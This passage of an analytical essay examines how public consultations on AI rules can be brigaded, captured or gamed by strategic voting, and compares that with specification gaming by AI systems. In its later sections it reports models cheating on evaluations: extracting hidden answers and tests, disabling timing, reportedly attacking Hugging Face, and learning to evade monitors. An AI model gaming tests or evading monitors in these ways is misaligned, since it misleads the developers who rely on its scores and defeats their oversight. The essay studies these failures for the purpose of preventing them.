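An organiser who wants to avoid vetoes could give each group a share of the final list, and Grossi describes rules that aim to do this. On a list with 75 places, if a group with at least 6/75 of the participants agrees on six statements, the list should include at least six that the group supports. The 100 dissenters are 9% of the participants, so they could secure six places but couldn't stop the other 1,000 people from filling the rest.

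Participants may prefer this kind of approach. In a randomised trial by Venkat that Gelauff cites, people felt better represented by a summary from a method based on voting theory than by one from Polis. But a coalition could fill its six places with principles that everyone else detests by supporting only those principles. This is tolerable in a report on public opinion, where readers can see the disagreement, but more dangerous in instructions for one AI model, which would have to follow those six principles along with the other 69. The blind users would also be worse off in one respect, because six places of their own wouldn't stop the majority from adopting the five-word limit.

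### Telling a brigade from a minority

Gelauff recommends that organisers repeat the analysis after voting ends, when they can clean the data and choose a clustering method deliberately. Polis's exported data include the time of every vote, so outsiders could also look for bursts of near-identical voting.

Such a burst is only a reason to look further. If a charity for blind people puts the link in its newsletter, its members will arrive together and vote alike on the statements the newsletter mentions. An organiser who can delete the votes of suspected brigades can delete these members' votes too, and may sincerely believe that this protects the result. To limit that discretion, the organiser could publish the criteria for removing votes before the consultation opens, and the rankings with and without the suspicious votes afterwards. If the same principles come top in both rankings, there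 is no need to settle who cast the suspicious votes.

It would also help to know beforehand how fragile the ranking is. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) measures a rule's robustness by how far an attack moves the scores of targeted notes from what honest raters alone would have given them. An organiser doesn't know which voters are honest, but could add simulated dissenters equal to 5% of the participants to data from a pilot and count how many of the top 75 statements drop out. If a third of them do, the organiser should change the scoring rule or restrict who can take part, instead of admitting anyone with the link.

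## Exaggerated and insincere answers by genuine participants

A participant may gain by giving an answer they don't believe, even if the organiser admits only verified people, gives each of them one response, and manages to stop them from coordinating.

### One exaggerated rating

Five people rate how readily a chatbot should volunteer its own opinion, from −10 (never) to 10 (always), and the organiser sets the chatbot to the average. Their honest answers are 2, 3, 4, 5 and −4, which average 2. If the last person answers −10 instead, the average falls to 0.8, which is closer to what that person wants and further from what everyone else wants.

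The others can retaliate. If all five exaggerate as far as it suits them, those who want 3, 4 and 5 answer 10, and the one who wants −4 answers −10. The person who wants 2 has to answer −10 to keep the average at 2, which happens to be the average of the five sincere answers. But the ratings show three people at one extreme and two at the other, when four of the five wanted something between 2 and 5. An organiser who published these ratings would report a deep division that doesn't exist.

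The median, or middle answer, is much harder to move. Here it is 3, and it stays at 3 if the last person answers −10, because their answer was already below it. They can move it only by answering above 3, which pushes it further from what they want. With an even number of people, the organiser should decide beforehand which of the two middle answers counts, because averaging them would again let people gain by exaggerating.

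A rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever gain by misreporting their view. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits the economist Duncan Black with first showing that the median is strategyproof. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) identifies which other rules are strategyproof when the options lie on a single line, preferences are single-peaked, and each person reports only their favourite point. In this setting, a strategyproof rule that also treats everyone alike and never picks a point that all participants would agree to change must be a median of their answers and some fixed extra votes. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) calls these extra votes "phantom voters".

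The organiser chooses the phantoms, so a strategyproof rule can still favour one end of the scale. With five participants there are four phantoms. Two at each end cancel out and leave the ordinary median of 3. Three at −10 and one at 10 give a result of 2, and all four at −10 give −4, the lowest answer anyone gave. Participants can't gain by lying under any of these rules, but an organiser who wants a reticent chatbot would prefer the last.

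The median's resistance to false answers also depends on single-peaked preferences. Suppose someone thinks a chatbot should always give its opinion (10) or, failing that, never give it (−10), and finds anything in between confusing. If the other four people answer −10, −10, 0 and 10, an honest answer of 10 produces a median of 0. A false answer of −10 produces a median of −10, which this person prefers.

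### Choosing among three or more options

Many choices about AI don't fit on a line. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to these choices. It covers any rule that picks one winner from at least three options using only people's rankings, without any element of chance, provided that every option can win and people may rank the options in any order. Under such a rule, either one particular person always gets their favourite, or in at least one situation somebody can get a better result by misreporting their ranking while everyone else is honest.

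*Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* (Slinko and White, 2013) gives a small example that can be applied to how a chatbot should respond to a user who has found a lump. The chatbot could estimate the risk of cancer, explain the possible causes, or only refer the user to a doctor. Two participants rank these options estimate, explain, refer. A third ranks them explain, refer, estimate, and a fourth ranks them refer, explain, estimate. Under the Borda count, an option gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. Ties go to "estimate".

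| Who falsely ranks "explain" last | Estimate | Explain | Refer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 5 | 3 | Explain |
| One of the first two participants | 4 | 4 | 4 | Estimate |
| Both of them | 4 | 3 | 5 | Refer |

Either of the first two participants can get their favourite option by lying, but if both lie, they get the option they like least. This risk might keep some people honest. However, Slinko and White prove that under every rule the theorem covers, there are situations in which someone can lie without this risk, provided that people with different preferences answer honestly.

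The theorem guarantees that some opportunity to gain by lying exists, but not that such opportunities are common or that anyone will spot them. To use one, a participant usually needs a fair idea of how others will vote. The theorem also doesn't apply to a majority vote between two options, where an honest vote is always best. The Snohomish panel's yes-or-no votes were therefore fairly safe from insincere voting, at least by members who judged each recommendation separately.

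Using medians doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate when principles compete for a limited number of places. Suppose there is room for one more principle, and four people rate principle A 1, 3, 5 and 9, and principle B 2, 4, 7 and 9. If a fifth person honestly rates A 8 and B 6, B wins with a median of 6 to A's 5. If this person rates B −10 instead, B's median falls to 4 and A wins. Statements also competed for places in the constitution in Anthropic's 2023 consultation, so participants could have voted against a statement they thought was good to make room for a favourite.

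### The scoring rule in CoVal

In OpenAI's CoVal dataset, only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it, and the scoring rule can give that one person a surprising amount of influence. To score a response with the full version of the dataset, Hitzig and colleagues add up the weights of the criteria it meets and divide by the highest achievable total. The weight of a criterion is

mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4).

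The fourth root of 16 is 2, so a criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one participant writes and rates 10 also has a weight of 10 × 1 = 10.

Someone who wanted to exaggerate would therefore gain the most by writing a new criterion. If 17 people have rated a criterion and one of them raises their rating from 4 to 10, its weight increases by only about 0.7. The same exaggeration about a criterion they wrote themselves adds 6. A participant might also be able to word one demand in three ways and rate each version 10, for a total weight of 30, because the full version keeps overlapping criteria.

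Hitzig and colleagues chose the fourth root to give widely rated criteria more weight, but with diminishing returns. One argument for this is that if the weight were the sum of the ratings, the criterion that 16 people rated would have a weight of 80, and a problem that only one person had noticed would hardly count. But asking even five other participants to rate each new criterion would show whether anyone else cared about it.

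CoVal is a research dataset, and its participants had no known reason to exaggerate. The shorter core version also works differently from the full version. It selects criteria by their average ratings and counts how many of them a response meets. The number of raters doesn't seem to affect this selection, so a criterion that one person rated 10 could be chosen over one that 16 people each rated 5, unless the merging of similar criteria or the human review prevented it.

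### Exaggerating without giving a number

Participants can exaggerate a preference even when their only task is to pick the better of two responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, people make many such choices, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response they picked. The method infers the strength of a preference from its consistency, so someone who picks the more detailed response 95 times out of 100 appears to care about detail more than someone who picks it 60 times. A participant with a mild preference for detail can therefore exaggerate it by picking the more detailed response every time.

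Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model each participant as placing hidden weights on the features of a response. Participants can answer as if their weights were different, and the developer wants the model that satisfies them most on average. One of their examples has two participants. Suppose the first cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, while response B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both participants are honest, A wins with a total satisfaction of 1 against 0.75. If the first pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first participant's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

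Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which a single liar makes the result almost as bad as it can be, however many honest participants there are. The liar slightly prefers one response and claims to care intensely about a feature that comes with it, though that feature matters to nobody. The others have only mild preferences, so the false claim outweighs them all. Few people could do this in practice, because the liar would need to know which features go together.

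Preventing all such lies can lead to a much worse policy for participants overall. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, and Gibbard's extension of it to rules that involve chance, to prove that with *k* participants any strategyproof method can do *k* times worse than the best policy. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a different favourite response, and that they all like one compromise almost as much. A method that follows one person, even one chosen at random, fully satisfies that person and nobody else, while the compromise would almost fully satisfy all 1,000. This is a worst case, and real preferences overlap far more.

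Their alternative is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each participant's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight on each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. The limit on what anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons each person makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

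This guarantee rests on the strong assumption that the developer can adjust each feature independently, for example by adding detail without making the response less warm. Some features can't be separated this way, since a response can't become more detailed and shorter at the same time. The method also needs a lot of data. The guarantee limits how far the policy can fall short of the best one, and one term in that limit is proportional to *k*/√*n*, where *k* is the number of participants and *n* is the number of comparisons each makes. To keep that term the same with 1,000 participants as with one, each would have to make a million times as many comparisons. OpenAI's participants ranked four responses to up to 20 prompts, which implies at most 120 comparisons each. The method may do better than its guarantee, but Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs rather than trials with real participants.

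*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under similar assumptions, a model trained with ordinary RLHF behaves on average as if it picked a participant at random for each question and answered as that person would. If one of ten participants prefers a cautious response 70% of the time but chooses it every time, the model gives that response about 3 percentage points more often. Appearing more certain always moves the model further towards a participant's preferred response, so participants gain most by exaggerating as much as possible.

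Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest counting only which side each person takes on each question, not how strongly they feel. Any such rule is strategyproof if an extra vote for a response never makes the model less likely to give it. This is compatible with the result of Kleine Buening and colleagues because every question has only two answers and the rule decides each question separately. Ordinary RLHF would also be strategyproof if everyone always picked the response they preferred, however slightly, because nobody could then appear any more certain.

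Ignoring how strongly participants feel protects against dishonest answers but reduces the total benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated this loss from real people's choices, using a rule that answers each question as a randomly chosen participant would. Compared with the best achievable result, the rule lost 15.7% of the total benefit on decisions about who should get a kidney, 26.0% on chatbot responses, 31.0% on distributing donated food and 41.8% on trolley problems, where a vehicle must hit one group or another. It lost more on the datasets where people were more evenly split. A majority vote on each question would probably lose less, because the random rule sometimes picks the less popular answer. Nobody knows how much benefit dishonest answers would destroy without this protection, so an organiser who expects few of them may be better off accepting the risk.

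### Other ways to reward honesty

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes people who give feedback as strategic once they understand how a developer will combine it. It also notes that RLHF implicitly uses a Borda count when differences between participants are hidden from the training method, so the trick in the example about the lump could work there too. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), Freedman proposes making the vote explicit. Software learns a model of each participant's preferences, and these models vote by ranking the chatbot's possible responses. Participants would have to lie before they knew which responses would be voted on, which should make precise manipulation harder. Resistance to strategic voting is only one consideration in choosing a voting rule, and Freedman mainly uses a form of instant-runoff voting because near-identical responses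 don't split the vote under it.

Another approach is to charge participants. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies a well-known scheme that charges each participant for the loss their answers cause to others. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. In a public consultation, payments would also give the most influence to the people who could best afford them.

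People may also stay honest if what they do to teach an AI system affects them directly, as *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) points out. An organiser could have each participant spend a month using a chatbot set to their own answers. Someone who falsely claimed to want a chatbot that never gives an opinion would then have to use one.

### Holding back in discussion

Participants can slant or withhold information during discussion, and no voting rule can remove that opportunity. Suppose a panel needs a unanimous vote to let a chatbot advise on doses of medicine. A nurse on the panel strongly supports this but knows of a case in which a chatbot got a dose wrong. If one cautious member would veto the proposal after hearing about the case, the nurse has a reason to keep quiet. Under majority rule, that member couldn't block the proposal alone, so the nurse would gain less by staying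 silent.

David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen published a mathematical model of this problem in 2006. Committee members in the model have private information and private preferences, and they talk before they vote. Unanimity is the worst voting rule for candour in this model. It can support full sharing of information only if everyone knows that all members want the same thing, and in that case any other rule can too. Majority rule can sometimes support full sharing even when members may want different things.

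Uncertainty about other people's preferences helps discourage insincere answers, because someone who doesn't know which way the others lean can't tell which slant would work. This is a reason not to open an assembly with a public show of hands, which would let a strategic member see whom to target. It is also a reason to avoid very high voting thresholds. The Snohomish panel's 80% rule let any six of its 29 members block a recommendation, which made it worth hiding a fact from quite a small group.

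The model assumes that members calculate carefully, but real groups seem to be more open. Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv later ran laboratory experiments in which groups chose by majority, two-thirds or unanimous vote, and members' interests sometimes conflicted. When members could talk first, they mostly revealed what they knew, and the voting rule made much less difference than it did without discussion. Laboratory groups play for small sums, though, and an engineer whose employer stands to lose a product has more reason to stay silent. Withholding a fact also works only if no other participant knows it, so it is most dangerous when one participant has all the expertise.

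### How much insincerity to expect

Most participants may simply say what they think, and the 2000 US presidential election offers some support for this. Slinko and White point out that George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, while 97,488 people there voted for Ralph Nader, who had no chance of winning. Nader voters who preferred Al Gore to Bush could have switched to Gore without any risk, and the result would have changed if fewer than 1% of Nader's voters had done so. This suggests that many voters were sincere, but we can't tell from Nader's total how many weren't, because it leaves out people who liked him best and voted for Gore.

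Careless answers may be a bigger problem than calculated ones. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly reversed people's stated preferences between texts, and participants failed to notice 91% of the reversals. People who miss such a change are unlikely to be following a careful plan. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many responses don't express a real opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent participants from existing data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

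Filtering out inconsistent participants could make strategic answers more influential. People who exaggerate can answer consistently and pass the filter, while honest people who found the choices hard may be removed.

Another reply is that one participant in a thousand has little reason to answer insincerely. The arithmetic supports this for a simple average, since one person in 1,000 answering on a scale from −10 to 10 can move the average by at most 0.02. Slinko and White also cite research on large elections in which voters form their views independently. It found that a group much smaller than the square root of the number of voters, which is about 32 for 1,000 voters, can rarely change the result, while a group much larger than that almost always can.

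However, a study with 1,000 participants may give some of them far more than a thousandth of the influence, as CoVal's scoring rule does for anyone who adds a criterion. A vote close to a threshold can also depend on one person, as the Snohomish vote on replacing staff probably did. And exaggerating on a rating scale takes no effort, so even a tiny chance of changing the result may tempt someone. If 100 of the 1,000 participants each decide independently to answer −10 instead of −4, the average falls by 0.6 without any campaign.

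Defenders of deliberation also argue that having to give reasons in public restrains people from making selfish demands. Someone who wants a chatbot to recommend their own company's products can't easily say so to a room of strangers, and may drop the demand. This is plausible, but people can also invent a respectable reason, and a secret ballot lets them vote for something they wouldn't defend aloud. Publicity can also make people less candid. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee became less willing to voice disagreement after the committee decided in 1993 to publish full transcripts of its meetings.

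OpenAI's participants explained their choices in writing but didn't have to defend them to one another, so they didn't face this kind of pressure. An organiser could test its effect by having a random half of participants explain their ratings to a small group before submitting them privately. If that half gave far fewer ratings of 10 and −10 than the other half, it would suggest that discussion reduces exaggeration, although some people might only have become shy about showing how strongly they feel.

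## Comparison with the gaming of outcome metrics

A participant who answers −10 instead of −4 exploits the rule that combines people's answers, and an AI system can similarly exploit the rule that scores its behaviour. If a developer who distrusts public processes instead trains a model on an outcome metric, such as user satisfaction, the model may learn to raise the score without satisfying users.

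### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its subject as behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without bringing about the result its designer wanted. For example, a student who copies someone else's homework gets the right answers but learns nothing.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the classic example in AI. Researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race quickly. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored 20% more on average than human players.

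More recently, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden tests. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted such attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider either figure a robust measurement.

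The boat program had no information about the purpose of a race, but recent models often seem able to recognise when they are cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. It found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who had attempted its tasks, though they were paid more for higher scores. They had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

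### Goodhart's law in a deliberation

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, all of which have counterparts in deliberation: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

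Regressional Goodhart happens because selecting for a high score also selects for luck and other errors in the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller people tend to be better players, but the tallest candidates won't be the best. The same problem arises when an organiser picks the most popular statements from a vote. Suppose the public's true support varies between statements with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and sampling adds an error with a standard deviation of 5. If both follow a bell curve, a statement that scores 20 points above average has true support that is, on average, 20 × 10² / (10² + 5²) = 16 points above average. The harm is small because nobody has cheated and higher-scoring statements are still more popular on average. A second vote by different people would give a fairer estimate of support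 for the winning statements.

In extremal Goodhart, a pattern that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. Wide agreement with a statement is usually a decent sign that the principle would serve people well, but for the statements with the most agreement, it may mainly be a sign that they are too vague for anyone to oppose. The pattern can also break down when developers apply a principle. People who want a chatbot to be less scary are probably thinking of everyday conversations, where less scary usually means better, not requests for horror stories.

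The harm from optimising an imperfect score depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a score that equals the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, optimising the score does little harm. If very large errors are common enough, the highest-scoring options get worse as their scores rise. Votes are fairly safe in this respect because no statement can get more than 100% agreement and an organiser chooses among a few hundred statements. Training a model searches vastly more possible responses, so it is more likely to find the rare one with an enormous error.

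Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes a measure directly, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. Quotas can have a similar effect. If volunteers for a panel happen to match the public in age and education, self-selection was probably mild, and their views may be fairly typical too. An organiser who uses quotas to produce the match gets the same demographic figures, but those figures are no longer evidence about self-selection. The quotas may still be worthwhile, because they give the panel the right number of older people, but the organiser shouldn't cite the match as proof that the panel's opinions are representative.

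Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. Similarly, the broadband industry hired contractors to find supporters for its campaign against net neutrality, and the contractors fabricated them. Manheim and Garrabrant link this variant to Campbell's law, which holds that the more a decision depends on a social indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator. Strategic participants therefore have less reason to manipulate an advisory panel that nobody listens to than one whose vote determines a model's rules.

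### How over-optimisation grows

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a developer optimises harder for an imperfect score. Developers often train a reward model to predict what people would prefer, then adjust a chatbot to score well on it. Collecting enough human judgements to check the result would have been expensive, so the researchers used one large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of humans. They trained smaller "proxy" models on its preferences, selected responses with a proxy, and used the gold model to measure how good those responses were.

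The simplest method of selection is best-of-*n*, in which a model writes *n* responses and the proxy picks its favourite. Let *d* be the distance from the starting model, defined by

*d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Gao and colleagues found that the true reward, as judged by the gold model, follows

*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *a* measures how fast selection helps at first and *b* how fast the proxy's errors catch up. The reward peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and returns to its starting value at *d* = *a*/*b*. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1, it rises to 2.5 at *d* = 5 and is back to zero at *d* = 10. Beyond that, the selected responses are worse than ones picked at random, even though the proxy rates them higher than ever.

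With those numbers, a developer would need about 200 billion responses to reach the peak, so over-optimisation would hardly matter. But the peak comes much sooner if *b* is larger. If *b* is 0.2, it comes at *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 responses. The experiments used up to 60,000 responses, where *d* is about 3.2. Larger proxies and more preference data reduced the damage.

Reinforcement learning, which changes the model rather than choosing among its responses, follows a slightly different curve, *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*), with its own values of *a* and *b*. This curve also rises and then falls. Training can exploit a consistent error better than a random one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an AI judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Noise varies from one answer to the next, but a judge biased towards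 long answers will reward length every time.

The 2022 experiments left open how much preference data a given amount of optimisation requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly with *d* or the square root of ln *M*, whichever is smaller, where *M* is the number of comparisons people make. A developer should therefore stop when *d* reaches about the square root of ln *M*, a limit that rises slowly as more people take part. If 1,000 participants make 120 comparisons each, *d* can safely reach about 3.4, ignoring constants. With 300 million participants, it can reach about 4.9, so 300,000 times as many people allow a gain only about 44% larger.

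A captured process produces a different kind of error, which arises when the process sets the target and need not grow afterwards. Suppose a fair process would set a chatbot's readiness to refuse requests at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a captured one sets it at 7. A model that follows the target perfectly is off by 2, and training it for ten times as long won't increase that error, because the target is still 7.

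This holds only if the target is a level. If the captured process produces a rule that refusing more is always better, training has no stopping point, and the error grows as training continues. Developers can turn a level into a direction without noticing, as Anthropic's team may have done with its "least scary" principle. The public may have wanted an AI that isn't very scary, which is a level, but the principle always favours the less scary response.

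Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not the gap between people's stated preferences and what they really want. The gold model was right by definition, so the experiment would have given the same curve even if the process that produced the preferences had been captured.

### The two failures compared

| | Captured process | Gamed metric |
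|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Organisers, participants or outside campaigns | The AI system |
| When | Mostly before the target is final | During training and use |
| What it costs | Anything from nothing to millions of dollars | Almost nothing, since training already searches for high scores |
| Does it grow with the system's capability? | Not necessarily | It becomes more sophisticated, but not always more frequent |
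| How people detect it | They repeat the process or examine its records | They compare the score with a better judge |
| How to reverse it | Run a new process, then retrain | Change the score, then retrain |
| Whom it wrongs | Everyone who lost a fair say, even if the result is good | Mainly people who get worse results |

The cost of capture depends on the method. An organiser can control the agenda at no extra expense, because they have to write a remit anyway, whereas the broadband campaign cost $4.2 million. A model can game a metric without extra resources if it comes across a way to do so. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks but more than 43 times as often on another, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring program there. Publishing the rules of a consultation lets outsiders catch a dishonest organiser, but it also helps a coordinated minority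 plan its votes, much as seeing the scoring program may have helped o3 cheat.

Krakovna and colleagues expect gaming to become a bigger problem as AI improves, because a better system can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss. The evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of model, both weak by today's standards, and found that the larger, at five times the size, did not over-optimise any more than the smaller. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews more recent evidence and concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. It is unclear whether they also cheat more often. Two of the studies it cites found that they generally do, each with one company's models as an exception, and another found the opposite.

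AI systems can game metrics in worryingly sophisticated ways. Rogero reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. Capture of a public deliberation doesn't depend on how capable the AI system under discussion is, since a narrow remit works as well for a simple chatbot as for an advanced one. But better AI also makes persuasive advisers and fake comments cheaper to produce, so capture may become easier too.

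Both failures are easy to miss. METR looked for cheating in two ways, by examining unusually high scores and by having another AI model review transcripts. On one set of runs, both methods found the same two cases, the reviewer alone found two more, and the score check alone found one. Both may have missed others. Still, METR could read what the model had done and decide whether it was cheating. An auditor of a public process has no comparable record of the organiser's motives, and often can't tell what a fair process would have concluded.

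A metric may start to reward the wrong thing without warning. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. The company had trained a "Nerdy" personality with a reward for playful language, and the reward turned out to favour mentions of creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The company first looked into the model's verbal habits because users complained that it was overfamiliar, and a researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked to include them in the check.

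The goblins also proved hard to remove. OpenAI retired the personality, dropped the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company had to add a ban on mentioning the creatures to that model's coding instructions. More serious gaming may be harder to reverse. METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and suggests fixing the loophole in the scoring program instead.

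The organiser can repeat a captured consultation, and the developer can retrain the model on the new result, without any technical breakthrough. The obstacle is political, because somebody benefits from the old result and can defend it as the will of the public. Anyone who objects to the captured rule may then seem to be opposing a democratic decision, whereas someone who objects to goblins is only disagreeing with OpenAI.

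The two failures also wrong people differently. When a model games a satisfaction score, its users get worse answers, and the developer may be as much a victim as they are. When an organiser captures a process, the people affected lose their say, which wrongs them even if the resulting rule is good. Steingrüber and Baum warn that some procedures are democratic in name only. They give a knockout bowling tournament as an example of a poor way to turn people's input into rules. The winner might happen to choose excellent rules for a chatbot, but their quality would give the losers no more reason to accept them.

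### The case for procedures and the case for metrics

The strongest argument for procedures is that people can raise problems nobody had thought to measure. A satisfaction score can't show that a chatbot has made its users lonelier unless it includes loneliness, but a participant can say so. People also seem less inclined than models to exploit loopholes, if METR's human testers are typical. If the panel makes a mistake, its written decision stays the same while the model improves.

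The weak premise is that the decision remains a written rule for people to interpret. An AI company normally has to convert the rule into a training signal, and the model can then exploit any gap in the wording. The comparison with METR's testers also understates how far people might go to game a consultation, because the testers stood to earn a bonus, whereas a company that commissions a consultation may have billions of dollars at stake.

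Defenders of metrics can reply that a metric is much easier to test than deliberation. A developer can try a metric on thousands of responses, find where it goes wrong and fix it quickly, while a citizens' assembly takes months and nobody can rerun it with one speaker changed. Researchers have also developed ways to make metrics harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes ignoring a random selection of the scoring criteria at each training step, so that a model can't adapt to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty criteria before training starts.

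Testing a metric requires a better standard to compare it with. A programmer can check code with hidden tests, but there is no such test for whether a chatbot should share its opinion of a political candidate. The natural authority on that question is the people affected, so the developer still needs a procedure for consulting them. Someone also has to choose the metric, and usually does so without asking the public.

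A perfect metric would remove the need for a better judge, but building one is close to impossible. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, call a metric "unhackable" if raising the expected score can never lower the expected true reward. Aouad and colleagues describe the result as showing that any non-trivial metric that meets this condition must rank a model's possible policies in the same order as the true reward. To build such a metric, a developer would already have to know which of any two policies is better, and the public process was supposed to find that out.

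### How one failure leads to the other

Procedures and metrics are often stages of the same project. A panel agrees on principles, the company turns them into a rubric (a list of criteria for a good response), an AI checker decides which criteria a response meets, and training rewards the model for meeting them.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the later stages. They trained models on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that an AI checker marked as met. Every 25 steps, three stronger AI models looked at the criteria for which the response had newly earned credit.

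With a weak checker, the reward kept rising long after real improvement had stopped. The share of new credits that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific questions. With a better checker, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak checker lost a quarter of its gains by the end, while the one trained with the better checker kept improving.

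Even with the better checker, problems remained because the rubrics were incomplete. Strong AI judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, while those without it preferred the original model's. Training had made responses more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The judges were all AI models and the rubrics didn't come from a public process, so this isn't direct evidence about a citizens' panel. But a panel's list of principles would probably leave out at least as much as a rubric written for a single medical question.

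The most common checker error, accounting for a third of more than 53,000 cases, was to give credit for a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. Organisers of consultations create such criteria whenever they merge similar statements, which makes the list shorter for human readers but probably easier for a model to game. For example, if a checker used Anthropic's merged principle about the common good, peaceful dialogue and flourishing communities, a model might earn full credit for some soothing words about dialogue.

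A captured target can therefore also become over-optimised, and the combination is worse than either failure alone. Suppose the earlier curve, *d*(1 − 0.1*d*), still describes the gain the developer sees, but capture makes the target serve the public only 60% as well to begin with, so the public's benefit is *d*(0.6 − 0.1*d*). The developer, who judges success by the captured target, stops at *d* = 5 and sees a gain of 2.5, while the public gains only 0.5.

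| Distance *d* | Gain according to the captured target | Public's actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | −4 |

The public would have done best if training had stopped at 3. With capture, optimisation can safely go only a little over half as far as it could without it, but the developer's measurements don't show this. The target in this example is a direction rather than a level, so the loss from capture also grows with training. The numbers are invented, and real capture wouldn't necessarily lower one coefficient and leave the other unchanged.

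Rewards can also affect behaviour they were not meant to cover. OpenAI applied the creature-friendly reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality. If a panel approved a rule only for political questions, training on it could change how a model discusses history or a family argument. An audit of the panel's deliberations wouldn't reveal this effect on subjects the panel never discussed.

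The distortion can start even earlier, with what companies measure. Edelman and colleagues describe how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes "engagement" in the software that recommends posts, "daily active users" for the company and "quarterly revenue" for its investors. Each is a reasonable measure of the one before, but investors who press for more revenue may end up reducing meaningful connection.

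### When the process has metrics of its own

Public processes have their own measures of success, including the number of participants, the quotas met, the level of consensus and participants' satisfaction. An organiser can do well on all of these and still run a bad process.

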